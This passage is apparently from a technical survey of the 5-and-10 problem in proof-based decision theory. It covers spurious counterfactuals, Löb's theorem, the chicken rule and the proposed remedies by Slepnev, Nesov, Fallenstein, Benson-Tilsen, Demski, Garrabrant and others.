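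gRR's last attempt gave the world a stronger proof system than the agent's, consisting of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The world searches in this system, up to some very large length, for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. Otherwise it pays 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. gRR argued from Löb's theorem that the world finds the proof and the agent takes action 1.

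orthonormal later edited *Decision Theories* to credit gRR with a proof that a malicious game can fool an agent whose own reasoning module is good. The argument in the thread has a gap, though. It assumes that if action 1 pays more than anything else, no other action can meet the agent's test for being best. Slepnev pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the agent takes action 2 and gets 0, then "action 2 gives 0, and any other action gives at most 0" is true, whatever action 1 would have paid. gRR didn't answer this in the thread. Benson-Tilsen returned in 2014 to agents that know the order of their own proof search.

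### Keeping spurious proofs out

Two other posts from March 2012 help clarify what makes a proof searcher well-behaved. On 9 March, Nesov (2012) had already warned in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that correctness wasn't enough. A contrived but correct proof system could list a spurious theorem first, and an agent that stopped there would act on it. Nesov thought the system had to be "natural" in some sense, so that the right theorems came first.

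His remedy borrows from the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The chicken rule applies the same trick to the agent's own reasoning, but Slepnev's December 2011 version needed an oracle. Nesov noticed that an agent without an oracle has to stay unpredictable to itself only until it acts.

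Suppose the natural proofs in Newcomb's problem have length at most L. Before it decides, the agent checks every proof up to slightly more than 2L, and if any of them shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action. If a spurious theorem about an action had a proof of length at most L, the agent could combine it with the natural theorem about the same action. Because the two theorems give different payoffs, together they would prove, in little more than 2L, that the agent won't take the action. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no spurious proof of length at most L.

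The drawback is that someone has to know L in advance. A reader pointed out that extending the check changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L again. Nesov agreed. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't depend on the agent's code.

Nesov hoped to extend the method to other agents' decisions. He considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has so little computing power that the agent can simulate it. If the agent knows the prediction before it acts, it seems bound to take both boxes, and the predictor must expect that. Nesov suggested that the agent make itself unable to prove what the prediction is, while still able to prove what it would be if the agent took one box. He wrote in the comments that this combination might be what it means to control an event. He left the analysis as an open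 problem.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, from 20 March, removes the need to know L. The world is again the one that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else, and the agent works in three steps:

1. Search for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u" until every action has at least one.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that shows the agent won't take some action. If there is one, take that action.
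3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest u.

Suppose step 1 finds the spurious theorem "A()=2 implies U()=0". Its proof has to state the theorem, which includes the code of U(), so L is probably greater than the length of that code. In a world this simple, a limit of 10^L is then easily long enough for a proof that the agent won't take action 2, which combines the spurious theorem with the natural proof that action 2 yields 10. Step 2 finds that proof and the agent takes action 2, which contradicts the proof. This can't happen if the system is sound, so step 1 finds only the natural theorems.

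Nesov explained that the agent takes the first argument it finds for each action and then defends it against "any close competition". A reader asked why the check had to go as far as 10^L when L + 1 seemed sufficient. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. He had chosen a fast-growing function partly for "psychological reassurance" and partly because it made it easier to prove things about the agent.

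Slepnev expected the agent to fail in worlds where spurious proofs were exponentially shorter than natural ones, though he hadn't yet found such a world. His example of 25 March suggests where to look for one, because a long enough computation in the $10 branch would make the natural proof longer than 10^L. That would disable the safeguard, but it alone wouldn't show that the agent finds a spurious proof.

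Rewriting U() as an equivalent program can also break the guarantee, since it changes the lengths of the proofs. Slepnev accepted this. Two world programs count as equivalent if they return the same value, and he didn't want an agent to treat all such worlds as the same decision problem.

### Valid proofs and good choices

The agent of 25 March already checks proofs perfectly, so checking them more carefully would not help. orthonormal considered forbidding a program from deducing its own output, but a program can prove a harmless-looking statement that encodes the forbidden one, and no program can recognise every such encoding. Another idea was to have the program deduce only what its opponent would do, then look up the payoff. That requires someone to supply the correct payoffs, and spurious deductions about the opponent could still lead the program to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

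Nobody had a test that separated silly counterfactuals from serious ones, so it is hard to say what the agent did wrong. An action is optimal if no other action would have led to a better outcome. If "would have led to" is read as a material implication, X shows that taking the $5 was optimal, and an equally true statement would show the same for any other action the agent might have taken. Slepnev's objection to the choice depends on a different reading, in which action 2 would have yielded 10, but he had no general definition of that reading.

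Slepnev could at least define optimality for the oracle agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, relative to its formal system. The agent returns whatever action the system proves to be optimal, if there is one. This works because the oracle lets the agent prevent the system from proving what it will choose, which an ordinary program that halts cannot do. Slepnev told a commenter that the group was not yet trying to build a good optimiser and was still "trying to define mathematically what optimization means".

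## Which agents are vulnerable: work since 2013

Slepnev's March 2012 agent took the $5 because another program gave it a bad proof. It was still unclear which agents would fail without being given one. In December 2013, at a MIRI research workshop, Fallenstein wrote a short note that sorts agents by what they have to prove before they act.

### What the agent has to prove

The safe agent in the note, a type Fallenstein calls a satisficer, comes from work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. It takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as "U() is at least 7". In the choice between the two bills, only taking the $10 meets that goal. A false premise can't mislead this agent, because the only implication it relies on is about the action it then takes. The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 might take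 the $5 without making a mistake.

A maximiser needs a value for every action, including the ones it rejects, so a spurious counterfactual about a rejected action can affect its choice. The same problem can affect the "meliorizer", a more modest agent that Fallenstein considered because realistic agents can rarely prove that they have found the best action. A meliorizer has a fallback action and abandons it only if it finds a proof that another action yields more. If the fallback is the $10, the agent has to put a value on the $10 before rejecting it, so a spurious counterfactual can mislead it just as it misleads a maximiser. Fallenstein noted that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this agent.

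Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a program of almost exactly this kind. The world pays whatever number the agent returns, 5 or 10. The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form

"A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y,"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. A reader would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let X be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. As in Slepnev's example, a proof of X would lead the agent to take the $5 and so make X true, and Löb's theorem then guarantees the proof.

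Here the agent also does the job of Slepnev's program Q. It stops searching only when it finds a proof in favour of the $5, so, like Q, it passes over the natural proof that the $10 pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. If the agent instead acted on the first proof it found about either bill, its choice would depend on the order of the search.

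The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof of X, so this agent might stop searching before it finds one. Bounded forms of the theorem account for proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses one to analyse DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, a short enough proof that they cooperate would lead both copies to cooperate, making the proof's conclusion true. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists whenever the limit is large enough. Earlier derivations assumed that the system could check a proof in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length, but the 2026 paper needs only a polynomial bound.

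DupocBot cooperates for the same circular reason that the other agent takes the $5. Whether a self-fulfilling proof does harm therefore depends on which action it triggers.

### The first payoff tested

An agent can compare actions without running into the 5-and-10 problem. Slepnev's 2010 agent does so safely because it collects every theorem it can prove within its limit before it chooses. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) identifies which comparisons go wrong for a simple class of agents.

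The agent has a halting oracle and no chicken rule. For each action, it has a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. It goes down the list, using the oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to each payoff, and records the first payoff for which there is a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and the true payoff of each action is provable.

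Benson-Tilsen first proves that the agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff it tests for that action. If both the true payoff and a wrong one are provable, then every payoff on the list is provable, so the agent must have stopped at the first.

Now let the true payoffs be 5 and 10. The agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. Its reasoning can be traced like this:

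1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
2. Then it also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent tests 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10.
3. For the $5, the agent tests the true payoff first and records 5.
4. The agent takes the $5, so it doesn't take the $10.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. The four steps don't use the true payoff of taking the $10, so the agent would still take the $5 if that payoff were raised to a million dollars.

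Suppose instead that the agent tests 0 first for both bills, and that ties go to the $10. Step 3 no longer works, because the agent might record 0 for the $5 and then take the $10 on the tie. But the argument works in the other direction. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, the agent records 0 for the $5 and either 0 or 10 for the $10, and takes the $10 in both cases. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $5. The agent correctly takes the $10, but its estimate for the $5 is wrong. If ties went to the $5, it would take the $5.

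With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when that action's true payoff and first tested payoff are both higher than the first payoff tested for the better action, with ties decided by the agent's own rule. Benson-Tilsen proves a similar result for any finite number of actions. In every case, the choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff tested for it.

In 2012 orthonormal asked whether an agent with a halting oracle could be fooled in some world. Benson-Tilsen's example shows that this can happen in an ordinary world if the agent lacks the chicken rule. It is possible because the agent knows how its own search works. The Löbian argument must show that if a proof exists, the agent acts on it, which usually requires knowing the order in which the agent looks for proofs. With an oracle, the agent can find any provable payoff, so only the order of the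 list matters.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the only search orders that guarantee the best action in every such world are those that begin each list with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity if there is no highest. If Peano arithmetic then proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would record infinity for it and take an action with that score. The agent would therefore take an action that the system had ruled out, which can't happen if the system is sound. This is another form of the chicken rule. Other orders can still succeed by luck, as the one with two zeros does.

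### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with this result, and described the rule as a way for an agent to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule or delete it. The rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. If such an agent is certain that it won't take some action, it can't calculate what to expect from taking it, because that means conditioning on an event of probability zero. The obvious remedy is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in the main framework then available, this might raise that action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

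In March 2013 a LessWrong contributor found a more specific fault. Slepnev's oracle agent has to check its actions in some order, and that order can affect whether it chooses at all. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that checks defection first cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and so does an agent that checks cooperation first. But when these two agents play each other, the one that checks defection first gives up without choosing.

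Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and by the chicken rule each agent would take the action it checks first. The first agent would defect and get 5, and the second would cooperate and get 0. Anything Peano arithmetic proves must also hold in this hypothetical case, so it can't prove that the first agent gets anything but 5 by defecting, or that the second gets anything but 0 by cooperating. The second agent won't cooperate for 0, so the first can't actually get 5 by defecting. A sound system therefore can't prove any value for defection, and the agent gives up.

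Garrabrant raised another difficulty in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the argument in *Embedded Agency*. The chicken rule assumes a system that draws every available conclusion. A more haphazard theorem prover might never produce "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The second statement wouldn't trigger the rule, but the agent could use it to complete the Löbian argument.

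### Doing without the rule

Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017) rewrote the oracle agent in provability logic, which has a symbol for "Peano arithmetic proves that". The agent considers a finite number of actions and outcomes. It finds every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome" and takes the action from the statement with the best outcome. Slepnev remarked in the comments that the chicken rule was gone and that "I can't remember why we needed it anymore".

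Demski answered that the chicken rule is still there implicitly, because any action the system rules out will provably lead to the best outcome. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2011 agent looked for only one value per action, which explains why it needed a separate rule. The new agent is close to Slepnev's 2010 agent but uses an oracle instead of the length limit. Nesov has since told a LessWrong user who rediscovered the chicken rule that the provability-logic version doesn't need it.

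Some spurious proofs survive in this version. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10, Peano arithmetic can prove that it takes the $10, and therefore also that taking the $5 would pay 10. The agent finds this second proof, sees a tie, and takes the $10 anyway. Fallenstein corrected Slepnev's claim that no spurious implications were provable. The correct claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. orthonormal was pleased to learn that only the "malignant" ones had to be eliminated.

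In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein explains how to translate an oracle agent and its world into formulas of provability logic. Nobody can build the oracle, but an ordinary program can, at least in principle, solve these formulas to work out what the agent does.

An agent can choose well, however, without having a good account of what its other actions would have led to. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome being considered. This works when the agent evaluates its own options, but it can fail when the agent evaluates another program, such as one that always returns "Low" in a world where "High" yields 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that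 if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. The method may recommend "Medium" as a result. It gives the right answer about the agent's own options only because the agent would act on a wrong answer, and the result would contradict the proof.

Fallenstein tried to repair this in *Third-person counterfactuals* by ignoring any implication about an action that the system proves won't happen. For the program that always returns "Low", the new definition gives no answer about the other two actions, which seems reasonable. But Fallenstein found a variant of the 5-and-10 problem on which it fails. Action 2 always pays a middling amount. Action 1 pays the most, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays the least. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, an agent that took action 1 would get the most, but the provability-logic agent takes action 2. According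 to Peano arithmetic, the agent would take action 1 only if the implicit chicken rule made it do so, and then action 1 would pay the least. The rule keeps action 1 possible, but only in a strange situation from which the agent learns nothing useful about taking it.

### Bets that nobody settles

The same failure can occur in agents that don't use proofs. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. In Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $10 would turn out badly if the agent took it. The agent acts on the market's probabilities and takes the $5. This voids the bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The trader is much like the module in the 2010 discussion that asserted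 only truths.

Garrabrant considered having the agent occasionally try each action at random, as a counterpart to the chicken rule. The agent then learns to take the $10 nearly every time. But some actions are too dangerous to try even once, and an action taken at random may have different effects from the same action taken on purpose. For example, suppose a predictor offers a large reward if it expects the agent to take the $5. The agent's random choices don't affect the prediction, so the agent learns to take the $10 and misses the reward. Slepnev had made a similar objection to random actions in 2011.

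A commenter suggested that the approximation caused the problem, since agents with oracles don't have it. Someone agreed in reply that the market could handle this example if it gave proved statements a probability of 1 and respected ordinary logic. Garrabrant, though, was interested in decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### How much the problem matters

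Demski and Garrabrant treat the 5-and-10 problem as a central example of why an agent that is part of its environment needs a theory of counterfactuals. They stress that the error is stable, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad doesn't take it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the proof-based case, more thinking only helps the agent find the spurious proof.

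In an exchange reproduced under *Decision Theory*, Demski responded to the objection that people take the $10 without any trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10, Demski said, may also have absurd ideas about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it, but these ideas do no harm because the person takes the $10 anyway. An agent could also take the $5 while holding equally absurd ideas about the $10. Demski thought that people would rarely end up in that position, but that formal reasoners easily could if they reasoned about themselves in the same way as about everything else.

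Chris Leong, who has written several LessWrong posts on counterfactuals, thinks the problem is much narrower. In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Leong blames the attempt to use the "if" of formal logic as a counterfactual "if". Leong argues that almost any other design would avoid the problem, so a new theory deserves little credit for avoiding it. Jessica Taylor, whose work Leong was discussing, replied that evidential decision theory fails too, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expected value for the $10. Causal decision theory does give a value, but the calculation assumes a physically impossible event. Taylor described a demon that destroys the universe whenever anything violates physics. The demon should make no difference, since nothing ever violates physics, but it ruins the causal theorist's calculation.

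Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but still thought it was hard only for systems with this weakness. Garrabrant's market is also evidence against that view, because its conditional bets aren't material implications and the agent still takes the $5. Leong has better grounds for doubting that a solution to the two-bill case proves much. His own proposal, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, avoids supposing that a program returns something it doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, imagining a different decision means imagining a different past self, and therefore a different prediction.

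A later LessWrong post, *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, shows that the two-bill case can be easy to solve. To evaluate the $5, the agent imagines a new program that takes the $5 in this situation and otherwise behaves as before. It then proves how much that program would receive. The proofs are about programs with fixed answers, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply to them. Dai had done much the same in 2009 by writing "return A6" into the world program.

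One reader agreed that this worked but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory) and warned that it might fail on the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. One of the reader's examples was the absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the current one is the first or the second. The post's author replied that they had only aimed to get very simple decisions right.

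The author had already found a case where the method leaves the agent worse off. The agent and its opponent are programs that can read each other's code, and they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other program cooperate. To evaluate cooperation, the agent calculates what would happen if it were a program that always cooperates. Such a program would cooperate whatever the opponent did, so the opponent defects. The opponent also defects against a program that always defects. The agent therefore predicts defection whatever it does, and defects as well.
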